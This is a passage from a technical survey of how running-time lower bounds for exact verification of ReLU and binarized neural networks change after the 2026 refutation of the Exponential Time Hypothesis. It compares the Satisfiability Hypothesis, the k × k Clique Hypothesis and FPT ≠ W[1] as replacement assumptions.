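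P ≠ NP is also unaffected, since the new algorithms are not polynomial and do not speed up every NP-complete problem. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps, because translating these problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the similar example of graph problems whose solution must be connected, for which a natural encoding as a formula needs about n log n variables. Substituting n log n for n in the new bound gives an exponent of about n √log n · log log n, which is worse than exhaustive search's exponent of n. Whether the new algorithms speed up exact verification likewise depends on the size of the formula needed to encode a network.

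The strongest recent result related to P versus NP suggests that P ≠ NP. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as a long-recognized warm-up for P ≠ NP.

### How small the saving is

Exhaustive search has an exponent of n. The new bound multiplies this exponent by log log n / √log n, if we ignore the constant in the exponent and use logarithms to base 2. This factor is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.75 for n = 2^64. Halving the exponent requires n = 2^256, or about 10^77 variables.

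The ignored constant matters more than the factor itself. Using natural logarithms, as OpenAI does, Dias and Lima calculated that the general bound falls below 2^n at about 10^32 variables if the constant is 2, about 10^126 if it is 3, and about 10^3517 if it is 10.

OpenAI's paper states no constants, but others have extracted thresholds from the details of both algorithms.

| Algorithm | Result | Size |
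|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, interpolation | exhaustive search on every smaller input (Szeider) | 2^(10^10) variables |
| OpenAI, tensor networks | exhaustive search on every smaller input (Szeider) | 2^131071 variables and clauses |
| OpenAI, tensor networks, number of clauses proportional to n | proved running time stays above 2^n on every smaller input (Dias and Lima) | n + m = 2^(10^9) |
| Anthropic, as many clauses as variables | proved bound overtakes the best earlier algorithms (Majdoddin) | 2^33858 clauses, or about 2^420 after improvements |
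| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | the same, estimated (Majdoddin) | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, or 2^(8.6 × 10^9) after improvements |

OpenAI's tensor method has two thresholds. At an input size of 2^131071, the algorithm can start to do something other than exhaustive search, but the proof guarantees a gain only for far larger inputs. Even 2^420, about 10^126, exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

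Better engineering is unlikely to make much difference here. Majdoddin proves a lower bound for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's recursion, and estimates from it that no algorithm in the class can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. OpenAI's tensor method is outside this class, but Majdoddin estimates that it starts to gain only near 2^370,000 variables, even with every improvement that seemed justifiable. None of these algorithms makes any real formula easier to solve. They matter for lower bounds because the Exponential Time Hypothesis is about running times as n tends to infinity, so an algorithm that is faster only for enormous n can still refute it.

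### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed an older and weaker assumption in 1990.

The **Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH)** is the claim that, for every constant ε > 0, no deterministic algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas of length L, with clauses of any length, in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))).

SH rules out any algorithm whose exponent is a smaller power of L, such as L^0.99. The October algorithms reduce the exponent by less than a power, multiplying it by a factor of log log n / √log n. At n = 2^1000, that factor is about 0.32, while reducing the exponent from n to n^0.99 would divide it by 1,024.

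Many researchers use an equivalent version about 3-SAT, which several of them suggested within days of the refutation.

> **Weak ETH** is the claim that, for every constant ε > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in time O(2^(n^(1−ε))).

The name is ambiguous because earlier authors gave it to other conjectures, so Brunner and colleagues recommend the name SH. Their proof that the two are equivalent has two parts.

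The first part replaces long clauses with short ones. It splits each clause into a chain of two-way "or" operations, introduces a new variable for each result, and adds clauses of at most three literals that force the new variables to have the right values. This turns a formula of length L into a 3-SAT formula with O(L) variables and clauses. SH is therefore equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no 2^(O(s^(1−ε))) algorithm, where s = n + m.

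The second part relates s to n. An algorithm that is fast in terms of n is also fast in terms of s, because n ≤ s. The converse is harder, since a 3-SAT formula can have on the order of n³ clauses. Brunner and colleagues use sparsification, a method that splits a formula into several formulas with fewer clauses, at least one of which is satisfiable exactly when the original is. For any δ between 0 and 1, it produces 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) formulas with O(n^(1+Cδ)) clauses each, where C is a constant. Running a 2^(O(s^(1−ε))) algorithm on all of them takes time

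2^(O(n^(1−δ) + n^((1+Cδ)(1−ε)))).

Both exponents of n are below 1 if δ is small enough. For example, they are 0.95 and 0.945 when ε = 0.1, C = 1 and δ = 0.05. The resulting 3-SAT algorithm contradicts Weak ETH.

The equivalence matters because reductions usually produce instances whose size depends on both n and m. If a reduction increases the size only by a constant factor, ETH used to rule out 2^(o(s)) time for the target problem, where s is the size of the target instance, and SH still rules out 2^(s^(1−ε)) time. A general theorem covers reductions with larger increases. Under the randomized version of SH, the same results hold for randomized algorithms with small error probability.

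Lower bounds based on SH don't determine constant or logarithmic factors in the exponent. SH allows 3-SAT algorithms with exponents such as s/log s, so it can't separate a problem that needs 2^k steps from one that needs 2^(k log k). A stronger assumption could recover some of this precision. Xiaoyu Li proposed a family of hypotheses that exclude exponents of the form L/(log L)^c. The October algorithms refuted those with c < ½, and those with c ≥ ½ are open. SH has the advantage that it doesn't depend on a particular power of the logarithm.

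### The k × k Clique Hypothesis

In a technical note of 30 October 2026, Stefan Szeider proposed a way to keep the logarithmic factors. His proposal concerns a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid.

The **k × k Clique Hypothesis** is the claim that no deterministic algorithm can decide in time 2^(o(k log k)) whether a graph whose vertices are arranged in a k × k grid has a clique with one vertex from each row.

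Exhaustive search tries k^k = 2^(k log k) combinations. For k = 100, that is 10^200, while 2^k is about 10^30, so the log k factor in the exponent makes a large difference.

ETH implied this hypothesis through a reduction by Daniel Lokshtanov, Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh. Choosing one of the k cells in a row can encode log k bits, so k rows can encode a formula of size about k log k, and a formula of size s needs only about s/log s rows. A 2^(O(k)) algorithm for k × k Clique would therefore give a 2^(O(s/log s)) algorithm for 3-SAT. ETH ruled out that running time, but SH does not.

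The October algorithms don't seem to refute the hypothesis. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, considers the direct ways to write k × k Clique as a satisfiability problem. With log k variables per row, the formula has only k log k variables, but its clauses have up to 2 log k literals, and the algorithms' running-time bounds require a fixed clause length. With one variable per cell, the clauses that exclude pairs are short, but the formula has k² variables, which is far too many.

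One can also apply OpenAI's tensor method directly. Each pair of rows that contains two non-adjacent vertices adds about log k edges to the network. With q such pairs, the exponent is on the order of q log k / √log k, or q √log k. This is below k log k only when q is small compared with k √log k. A typical graph has about k²/2 such pairs, which is too many.

The hypothesis has the advantage of restoring many old bounds exactly. For example, Szeider used it to recover the bound that no algorithm finds a clique of size k among v vertices in F(k) · v^(o(k)) time. Verification with few inputs needs this kind of bound. The disadvantage is that the hypothesis is new. Researchers studied the problem for years, but they mostly treated its hardness as a consequence of ETH and had little reason to attack it separately.

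### FPT ≠ W[1] as a source of running-time bounds

The third assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], is that Clique has no deterministic algorithm with running time F(k) · v^c for any computable function F and constant c. It is much older than the refutation. Molter shows how to derive a specific exponent from it if the reduction from Clique produces an instance with a small enough parameter. Satisfiability with clauses of any length is an example.

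We assume for simplicity that the number of vertices, v, is a power of 2. The formula has k blocks of log v Boolean variables, and each block encodes one vertex. For every two blocks and every two vertices that are not adjacent, a clause rules out assignments in which the two blocks encode those vertices. A vertex counts as not adjacent to itself, so no vertex can appear twice. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the graph has a clique of size k. It has n = k log v variables and at most k²v² clauses.

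Suppose an algorithm decides satisfiability in time 2^(h(n)) times a polynomial in the length of the formula, where h(n) is o(n). Then for every whole number j there is a cutoff T(j) such that h(n) ≤ n/j whenever n ≥ T(j). We take j = k.

- If n ≥ T(k), then h(n) ≤ (k log v)/k = log v, so the factor 2^(h(n)) is at most v.
- If n < T(k), then 2^(h(n)) is at most 2^(T(k)), because we can assume h(n) ≤ n. (Trying all assignments takes only 2^n steps.)

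In both cases the total time is a function of k times a polynomial in v, which would make Clique FPT. But the definition of FPT requires the function of k to be computable, so T must be computable too. Ordinary o(n) notation only means that a cutoff exists, not that it is computable. Molter therefore writes o_eff(n) for exponents with computable cutoffs, and FPT ≠ W[1] rules out only those exponents. The restriction is mild for running times one would normally write down. For example, the exponent n/log n has the cutoff T(j) = 2^j.

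So FPT ≠ W[1] rules out a 2^(o_eff(n))-time algorithm for satisfiability with long clauses, although 3-SAT now has one. This also applies to verification, because the network from the previous section has one input per variable and needs only one hidden neuron per clause, however long the clause is. Under FPT ≠ W[1], exact verification therefore cannot be done in time 2^(o_eff(d)) times a polynomial in N, even with one hidden layer. The same reduction gives no useful bound in terms of H, because the number of neurons grows with the number of clauses, which can be as large as k²v².

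For graph problems, Molter recovers many bounds with logarithmic factors in the exponent. For example, Line Distortion asks how well the distances in a graph can match distances along a line. For distortion D, ETH excluded a running time of 2^(o(D log D)), and FPT ≠ W[1] excludes 2^(o_eff(D log D)). The new bound is weaker for coloring a graph that has a vertex cover of size p, where ETH excluded 2^(o(p log p)) but Molter's reduction excludes only 2^(O(p)).

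### How the three assumptions are related

Molter gives one known implication among the three assumptions. The k × k Clique Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], because it rules out algorithms for Clique that run in F(k) · v^(o(k)) time, and an FPT algorithm would be faster than that. The bounds that follow from FPT ≠ W[1] therefore also hold under the k × k Clique Hypothesis.

Nobody has shown that FPT ≠ W[1] implies the k × k Clique Hypothesis. A proof would have to use a fast k × k Clique algorithm to find a clique of size k in a graph with v vertices. The obvious method, adding rows until the grid is square, fails because each row needs a cell for every vertex. The grid then has v rows, and an algorithm that takes 2^(o(v log v)) steps is useless when k is small.

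No one has shown that FPT ≠ W[1] implies SH either. The encoding of Clique above has few variables but up to k²v² clauses. If SH were false, an algorithm could save a power of the formula's total size in the exponent of its running time, but an exponent such as (k²v²)^0.99 would still be far too large for an FPT algorithm.

The refutation of ETH also removed an old argument for FPT ≠ W[1]. An FPT algorithm for Clique would give a 2^(o(n)) algorithm for 3-SAT, which ETH ruled out. A 2^(o(n)) algorithm for 3-SAT now exists, and it doesn't contradict SH. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*, study three versions of ETH, which differ in how explicit a subexponential algorithm has to be. The weakest excludes only algorithms with computable cutoffs, and it is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], where M[1] is a class contained in W[1]. The October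 algorithms have explicit running times, so they refute this version too, and therefore FPT = M[1].

For exact verification, the choice depends on whether a bound is in terms of the size of the network or the number of inputs. SH suits bounds in terms of network size, such as H or N, because the reductions that prove them track s. For bounds in terms of the number of inputs, FPT ≠ W[1] is enough to show that a problem is not FPT. The k × k Clique Hypothesis gives the sharper exponent, but a result that needs only FPT ≠ W[1] is safer.

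### What became of the old bounds

Brunner and colleagues argue that many ETH-based bounds survive under SH with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. The table compares some old bounds with what now supports them. Each entry is a running time that the assumption excludes, up to polynomial factors. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree.

| Problem | Under ETH (historical) | Under an assumption that still stands |
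|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT, n variables | 2^(o(n)), now achieved | 2^(n^(1−ε)) under SH |
| 3-SAT on planar formulas, n variables | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(½−ε)) under SH |
| Vertex Cover, k chosen vertices | 2^(o(k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) under SH |
| Coloring, treewidth t | 2^(o(t log t)) | 2^(t^(1−ε)) under SH; 2^(o_eff(t log t)) under FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Clique, size k | F(k) · v^(o(k)) | the same under the k × k Clique Hypothesis |

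The reductions behind bounds of this kind are still correct, and proving a bound again often takes little more than changing the assumption. But as Szeider notes, every theorem that begins with "if ETH holds" or "if SETH holds" now has a false premise. Some of the conclusions are also false. For example, Vertex Cover and Independent Set on graphs with n vertices now have 2^(o(n)) algorithms, which ETH excluded. Other conclusions, such as the bound for Clique, may well be true but need another premise.

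SH can't replace SETH for problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms. For instance, SETH implied that finding two orthogonal vectors among N vectors takes close to N² steps when their dimension grows faster than log N. An N^1.9 algorithm would have reduced the time for k-SAT on n variables from 2^n to about 2^(0.95n), but SH ignores constant factors in the exponent. The lower bounds for exact verification concern exponential running times, so replacing SETH with SH weakens them much less.

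### Newer algorithms and the surviving assumptions

Several other conjectures were refuted in the same months. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes a conjecture about cliques in hypergraphs, whose edges join more than two vertices, and lists the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses among the others recently refuted. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) reports that its algorithm and OpenAI's refutation of ETH both rely on a new decomposition of the identity matrix. Closely related methods now work for both satisfiability and cliques, which is a reason for caution about the k × k Clique Hypothesis.

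In November 2026 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir also found a faster algorithm for cliques of size k in ordinary graphs. Brunner and colleagues explain why it doesn't refute the k × k Clique Hypothesis. An algorithm that takes v^(ak) steps, for some constant a, takes 2^(2ak log k) steps on a k × k grid, which has v = k² vertices. A smaller a reduces the constant factor in the exponent, but the exponent still grows as k log k. The faster algorithm doesn't refute FPT ≠ W[1] either, because the power of v still grows with k.

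The limits of the October methods bear on whether SH is true. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* shows, for networks with O(n) edges, that OpenAI's tensor method also counts solutions when each constraint involves up to n^(9/10) variables. However, the method still reduces the exponent by a factor of only about √log n. Majdoddin proves that a restricted family of algorithms similar to Anthropic's can never reach a running time of 2^(n^(1−c)) with constant c > 0. This supports SH only weakly, because a different method might succeed. Proving SH would also prove P ≠ NP, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) notes that unconditional lower bounds for general computation are far beyond current techniques.

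If SH failed, Brunner and colleagues suggest using a weaker conjecture, that satisfiability needs time 2^(L^β) for some constant β between 0 and 1. Lower bounds for verification would keep their form, but with a smaller power in the exponent.

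## Computing the running time that a reduction rules out

The network built from a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses has d = n inputs and H = n + m + 1 hidden neurons. We get a lower bound by supposing that a fast verifier exists, running it on this network, and comparing the total time with the minimum time 3-SAT needs under a hardness assumption. The bound depends on how much larger the network is than the formula, and on whether we measure the network in inputs, neurons or bits.

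### The old calculation under ETH

ETH ruled out any algorithm that decides 3-SAT on n variables in time 2^(o(n)) times a polynomial. Since d = n, a verifier with running time 2^(o(d)) times a polynomial in N would give such an algorithm, so the lower bound in d followed directly from ETH.

The bound in H is harder to derive because H also counts clauses, and n variables allow about (4/3)n³ different clauses of three literals. With n = 100, there can be 1.3 million clauses. A verifier that takes 2^(H/log H) steps would then need about 2^64,000 steps on the resulting network, while trying all assignments takes 2^100. The verifier therefore doesn't help us solve such a formula faster unless we first reduce the number of clauses.

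Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane proved that this is possible.

> **Sparsification lemma.** For every η > 0 there is a constant K such that every 3-SAT formula with n variables is equivalent to the "or" of at most 2^(ηn) formulas on the same variables, each with at most Kn clauses. An algorithm can list these formulas in time 2^(ηn) times a polynomial.

The algorithm looks for a literal, or a pair of literals, that many clauses of the same length share. Suppose 1,000 clauses contain X₁. If X₁ is true, all 1,000 are satisfied and can be removed, and if it is false, each loses a literal. The algorithm treats the two cases as separate formulas and repeats the search in each until no literal or pair occurs in too many clauses. With a suitable threshold for "too many", the number of cases stays below 2^(ηn). A smaller η requires a larger K. According to Brunner and colleagues, K is a constant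 power of 3/η, so if that power were 3, η = 0.1 would give K = 27,000.

Let c be the constant in ETH, so that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) times a polynomial. Suppose a verifier runs in time 2^(h(H)) times a polynomial in N, where h(H) is o(H).

1. Apply the lemma with η = c/3. This gives at most 2^(cn/3) formulas with at most Kn clauses each.
2. Build the network for each formula. It has at most (K + 1)n + 1 hidden neurons.
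3. Run the verifier on each network. Since K is a constant and h(H) is o(H), the exponent h(H) is at most cn/3 once n is large enough.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if the verifier finds a counterexample for any of the networks.

The total time is 2^(cn/3) · 2^(cn/3) = 2^(2cn/3) times a polynomial, which contradicts ETH. Each step is still correct, but contradicting ETH no longer proves a lower bound, because 3-SAT algorithms this fast now exist.

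### The exponent transfer theorem

SH rules out 3-SAT algorithms that run in time 2^(s^(1-ε)) for some fixed ε > 0, where s = n + m is the formula size. To apply it to another problem, we only need to know how large an instance the reduction produces, as a power of s. A reduction has blow-up exponent b if it turns every formula of size s into an instance of size at most s^(b+o(1)). The o(1) term absorbs logarithmic factors, so a reduction to size s log s still has b = 1. Instance size can be any measure k, such as the number of neurons. Brunner and colleagues extend a rule by Stearns and Hunt to prove the following.

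> **Exponent transfer theorem.** Suppose a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to some problem has blow-up exponent b > 0 in the measure k. If SH is true, then for every ε > 0 no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^(O(k^(1/b − ε))) times a polynomial in N.

The proof is a substitution. Suppose such an algorithm exists, and make ε smaller if necessary so that 1/b − ε is positive. Given a formula of size s, the reduction produces an instance with k ≤ s^(b+o(1)), and the algorithm's exponent on it is at most a constant times

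(s^(b+o(1)))^(1/b − ε) = s^(1 − bε + o(1)).

N is polynomial in s because the reduction takes polynomial time, so the other factor in the running time is negligible. For large s, the o(1) term is below bε/2. The algorithm would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(s^(1 − bε/2))), which SH rules out.

For the network with one hidden layer, H = s + 1, so b = 1. Therefore, for every ε > 0, SH rules out exact verification in time 2^(O(H^(1−ε))) times a polynomial in N.

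This bound in H doesn't need sparsification, because SH is stated in terms of the formula's length, which already includes the number of clauses. It also doesn't need clauses of three literals, because the network has one neuron per clause, however long the clause is. H is therefore at most L + 1 for any formula of length L (counting variables, clauses and literals), and we can start from SH in its original form.

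The new bound is weaker than the old one by only an arbitrarily small amount in the power of H, but we can infer little from it about networks of realistic size. SH rules out a running time of 2^(H^0.99) and allows 2^(H/log H). At a million neurons, the first exponent is about 871,000 and the second about 50,000, so the allowed running time is far shorter than the excluded one. It becomes the longer of the two only when H is near 2^1000.

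### Neurons, inputs and bits

The same reduction gives a different bound for each way of measuring the network. In the table, the running times in H and d may also include a factor polynomial in N.

| Measure | Size after the reduction | b | Excluded by ETH (historical) | Excluded by SH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons H | n + m + 1 | 1 | 2^(o(H)) | 2^(O(H^(1−ε))) |
| Inputs d | n | 1 | 2^(o(d)) | 2^(O(d^(1−ε))) |
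| Bits N, nonzero weights only | O(s log s) | 1 | 2^(o(N/log N)) | 2^(O(N^(1−ε))) |
| Bits N, full weight matrices | O(s²) | 2 | 2^(o(√N)) | 2^(O(N^(½−ε))) |

Other assumptions give stronger lower bounds than SH does in terms of the number of inputs, d. Molter's argument for long clauses already showed that FPT ≠ W[1] rules out a running time of 2^(o_eff(d)).

The hypothesis of Cygan and others, that satisfiability with clauses of any length has no 2^((1−ε)n) algorithm, implies a stronger lower bound. The reduction accepts long clauses directly and keeps d = n, so a verifier that takes 2^((1−ε)d) steps times a polynomial in N would refute the hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore rules out even 2^(0.99d) time for networks with one hidden layer.

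The last two rows of the table describe the same networks in different file formats. A list of the nonzero weights has at most 4m + 3n + 1 entries, and each entry needs O(log s) bits to record its position. A full matrix for the hidden layer has H · d entries, most of them zero. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, about 1,400 of its 50,100 entries are nonzero. Writing out the zeros squares the size of the instance and halves the power of N in the bound.

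This halving reflects a real difference between the formats. With one hidden layer, we can check all 2^H patterns, or list only the patterns that occur on full-dimensional regions, which takes about H^d = 2^(d log H) steps. A full matrix has H · d entries, so H · d ≤ N. If H is at most √(N log N), we use the first method. If H is larger, we use the second, because d is then below √(N/log N) and d log H is at most √(N log N). Either way, the check finishes in about 2^(√(N log N)) steps, so no argument could raise the exponent to N^0.51 in this format.

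In the sparse format, each neuron has at least one weight whose position takes about log H bits to store, so N is at least about H log H. Checking all 2^H patterns then takes 2^(O(N/log N)) steps, which is subexponential in N, so ETH never ruled out verification in 2^(o(N)) time. A bound stated "in the input size" therefore needs a definition of what is counted.

### What a larger blow-up costs

A reduction can enlarge an instance by any polynomial and still prove NP-hardness, but the more it enlarges the instance, the weaker the running-time bound it gives. Ignoring ε, the excluded exponent for an instance of size one million is 1,000,000 if b = 1, 1,000 if b = 2, and 100 if b = 3. Brunner and colleagues give Terrain Guarding as an example with b = 3. The task is to place as few guards as possible on a jagged skyline so that together they see all of it. For a terrain with n vertices, ETH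 excluded a running time of 2^(o(n^(1/3))), and SH excludes 2^(O(n^(1/3 − ε))).

Blow-up exponents multiply along a chain of reductions. Suppose a reduction first makes the 3-SAT formula planar, so that its variables and clauses can be drawn on a page without crossing connections, and then builds the network. The first step has b = 2 and the second has b = 1, so the chain only excludes 2^(O(H^(½−ε))). Extra layers can have the same effect. If a proof adds n layers, and each layer needs n neurons to pass all the inputs forward, H is at least n² and the exponent of H drops to ½. The bound in d doesn't change, because the number of inputs is still n.

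A parameter that is small compared with the formula lets the reduction rule out longer running times. Independent Set is the problem of finding k vertices with no edges between them. One reduction to it produces graphs whose rank-width r, a measure of structural complexity, is only about √s. With b = ½, SH excludes 2^(O(r^(2−ε))). This reduction takes 2^(O(√s)) steps rather than polynomial time, which the full theorem allows as long as the exponent is at most s^α with α < 1.

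### Do the new 3-SAT algorithms speed up verification?

Using the new algorithms for verification requires translating the network into a 3-SAT formula with few variables. For a formula with V variables, the exponent in their running time is on the order of V log log V / √log V, or V / √log V if the number of clauses is proportional to V. Checking all activation patterns of a network with H neurons has exponent H. So a translation helps only if V is less than about √log H times H, and √log H is about 4.5 for a million neurons.

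Many problems in NP fail this test, including Fortnow's examples, Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman. The hard cases of Subset Sum have n numbers of about n bits each. A circuit that adds them needs about n² gates, and the standard translation uses one variable per gate. The new algorithms can't reduce the resulting exponent of n² enough to beat the best known method, which takes 2^(n/2) steps. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow adds that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a 3-SAT algorithm with running time 2^(n^(o(1))), since translations can enlarge an instance by any polynomial.

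*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* shows that any problem with a subexponential reduction family (SERF) to 3-SAT also has a subexponential algorithm. For every η > 0, the family must contain a reduction that takes at most 2^(ηn) time and produces formulas with O(n) variables. Vertex Cover and Independent Set have such families, but none is known for the connectivity problems, whose natural encodings have about n log n variables.

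### Why real-valued inputs need too many variables

The same obstacle arises in exact verification of ReLU networks. The most direct translation represents a counterexample x in binary and adds a circuit that runs the network on it. The linear programs in the pattern-by-pattern method find x at a vertex of a region, where it solves d linear equations in d unknowns. Each coordinate is then a ratio of two d × d determinants. Even if all the coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, such a determinant can have about (d/2) log d bits, which is 332 bits for d = 100. The circuit has to process these bits on every connection. For a network with 100 inputs, 500 neurons and 1,900 connections, it would have more than 600,000 gates. The 3-SAT formula would have a variable for each gate, while the exponent in the pattern-by-pattern method's running time is only 500.

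Rounding the inputs to fewer bits would make the circuit smaller, but exact verification must distinguish an output that just meets the limit from one that barely exceeds it. Even log H bits per value would be too many, because V would then be at least on the order of H log H.

Another translation uses only the activation pattern, which has just H bits. The formula must then express which patterns occur. Consider n neurons that compute

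max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₃), …, max(0, x_n − x₁).

Any n − 1 of the differences can be positive together, but all n cannot, because they add up to 0. For n ≥ 4, a clause of three literals that rules out the all-positive pattern also rules out patterns that do occur. The formula therefore needs a clause with n literals, or extra variables. A natural choice is to record each input's position in sorted order, which takes log n bits per input and n log n in total. This is the same number of variables as in the connectivity problems, and it is again too many.

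One could also verify a network without formulas, by simulating a nondeterministic machine. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* shows that a deterministic machine can simulate t steps of a nondeterministic one in 2^(O(t/√log t)) steps. (The standard translation of such a machine into 3-SAT has about t log t variables, so the 3-SAT algorithms alone don't give a subexponential simulation.) A nondeterministic verifier can guess a counterexample and check it, but it generally has to read the whole network, so t is at least N. In the sparse format, N is at least about H log H, so the exponent t/√log t is at least about H √log H, which is larger than the pattern-by-pattern method's exponent of H.

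These calculations only show that the direct approaches fail, and a cleverer encoding might succeed. However, no paper from the first weeks after the refutation appears to give a subexponential exact verifier for ReLU networks. *Hyperlyve* (November 2026), which certifies the stability of dynamical systems with ReLU networks, still enumerates linear regions and proves that its certification problem is coNP-complete.

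The networks used to prove hardness are an exception. If a network built by the 3-SAT reduction has a counterexample, it also has one at a corner of the cube, so one bit per input is enough to specify a counterexample. An algorithm can read the original formula off the weights and solve it in 2^(o(H)) time. The lower bound from ETH, which ruled out 2^(o(H)) time, therefore no longer holds for these networks, although a verifier for all ReLU networks would have to handle many others.

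### Binarized networks, where the new algorithms do help

In a binarized network, the inputs and the neurons' outputs are bits, every weight is +1 or −1, and a neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold, so real numbers no longer cause difficulties. Let W be the number of connections, and assume that every input has at least one connection. The running time below is newly derived from the October algorithms and is not a published theorem.

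1. Negate each incoming bit that has weight −1 and adjust the threshold to match. A neuron with r connections now checks whether at least t of its r incoming bits are 1.
2. Count these bits with full adders. Each adder takes three bits of equal place value and returns a sum bit and a carry bit, so it reduces the number of bits by one. About r adders with five gates each are enough, and comparing the count with t takes O(log r) more gates.
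3. Do this for every neuron. To check local robustness, add a counter that limits how many inputs differ from the original, and a comparison of the outputs. The whole circuit has O(W) gates.
4. Introduce a Boolean variable for each gate, with at most four clauses of three literals that force it to equal the gate's output. Add a clause that requires the label to change.

The result is a 3-SAT formula with O(W) variables and O(W) clauses that is satisfiable exactly when the network has a counterexample. The second step accounts for most of the formula's size. Wu and Wang (2026) point out in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* that an ordinary encoding of a gate that counts its inputs needs auxiliary gates in proportion to the number of inputs.

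Wu and Wang also state the full version of Anthropic's theorem. Its exponent is the smaller of two expressions, one in the number of variables and one in the number of clauses. For 3-SAT, the second is O(m/√log m). With m = O(W), exact verification of binarized networks takes time

2^(O(W/√log W)),

which is 2^(o(W)).

A lower bound nearly matches this. We represent a 3-SAT formula with m clauses as a binarized network. One neuron per clause checks that at least one literal is true, and an output neuron checks that all m clause neurons are 1. The network has at most 4m connections, so b = 1 and SH excludes a running time of 2^(O(W^(1−ε))). ETH would also have excluded 2^(o(W)), but that conclusion is now known to be false.

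The improvement is only asymptotic, and it requires a sparse network. One can always verify a binarized network with d inputs by trying all 2^d input combinations. A fully connected network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has W = 79,400 connections. Even if the constant in the new algorithms' exponent were 1, that exponent, W/√log W, would be about 19,700, compared with 784 for trying every input. The new algorithms are faster only if W exceeds d by less than a factor of about √log W, for example when each input has a fixed number of connections and the network becomes very large. The speed-up begins only at sizes far beyond any real network, so there is no gain in practice. The same is true of the speed-up for 3-SAT.

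### The gap for ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, the pattern-by-pattern method takes 2^H steps times a polynomial, and SH excludes 2^(O(H^(1−ε))). SH does not exclude running times between these two, such as 2^(H/log H), but no known verifier achieves them. Before October 2026, ETH excluded every running time of the form 2^(o(H)).

Stronger assumptions can exclude part of this range. Li's hypothesis for a constant c ≥ ½ is that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). Because H is at most proportional to L, the hypothesis excludes verification in time 2^(H/(log H)^a) for every a > c. With c = ½, it excludes 2^(H/log H). Whether or not the hypothesis holds, a verifier that fast would solve 3-SAT faster than any algorithm now known.

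No reduction that turns 3-SAT formulas into networks with O(s) neurons can rule out a verifier with running time 2^(O(H/√log H)), because on those networks it would only match the October algorithms. A proof that verification needs 2^(cH) steps would have to start from a problem that those algorithms don't speed up, and its reduction would have to keep the number of neurons proportional to the exponent in that problem's running time. The clique problems that still have strong lower bounds don't obviously qualify, because their direct encodings need a neuron for every pair of non-adjacent vertices.

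## Does a small number of inputs make exact verification feasible?

The 3-SAT networks have one input per Boolean variable, so they don't show whether verification is still hard for networks with few inputs. If the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ are both fixed, an algorithm can verify the network in polynomial time by listing every region of the input space on which the network is linear. But the degree of the polynomial grows with d, and a reduction from a clique problem shows that this growth is unavoidable for exact verification if certain open conjectures are true.

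### Listing the linear regions layer by layer

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches between zero and positive where its weighted sum, including the bias, equals 0. With d inputs, these points form a hyperplane of d − 1 dimensions, which is a line when d = 2. The w hyperplanes of the first hidden layer cut the input space into at most O(w^d) full-dimensional regions. Within each region the layer's outputs are linear in x, so the neurons of the second hidden layer also switch at hyperplanes, though these differ from region to region. Each further hidden layer can therefore multiply the number of regions by O(w^d), which gives a total of at most O(w^((ℓ−1)d)).

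Froese and colleagues base an algorithm on this count. It keeps a list of regions. For each region, it stores the inequalities that describe the region and linear formulas for the sums entering the next layer. At the start, the list contains only the whole input space, with the formula W₁x + b₁. For each hidden layer, the algorithm goes through the list and does the following.

1. Take a region. Setting each of its stored formulas to 0 gives at most w hyperplanes.
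2. List the pieces into which these hyperplanes cut the whole input space, and record which neurons are positive in each piece. A 1986 method by Herbert Edelsbrunner and others does this in O(w^d) time.
3. Intersect each piece with the region by adding z ≥ 0 for every positive neuron and z ≤ 0 for every other neuron, where z is the neuron's sum. Use linear programming to test whether the intersection still has d dimensions, and discard it if not.
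4. For each intersection that remains, replace the other neurons by 0, compute the formulas for the next layer, and store the result in a new list.

After processing the last hidden layer, the verifier has a linear formula for f on each region. It then solves one linear program per region for each inequality in the description of Q, as in the pattern-by-pattern method. It can ignore regions with fewer than d dimensions because f is continuous and the full-dimensional regions, together with their boundaries, cover the input space.

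Suppose the three-neuron network that computes the larger of x₁ and x₂ feeds its output into a second hidden layer with the single neuron max(0, max(x₁, x₂) − 1). The first hidden layer produces four regions. The new neuron switches at x₁ = 1 in the two regions where x₁ is larger, and at x₂ = 1 in the other two. This splits three of the regions in two, but the line x₂ = 1 misses the fourth, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 0, so the third step discards the empty piece there. Seven regions remain, compared with 16 conceivable patterns for the four neurons.

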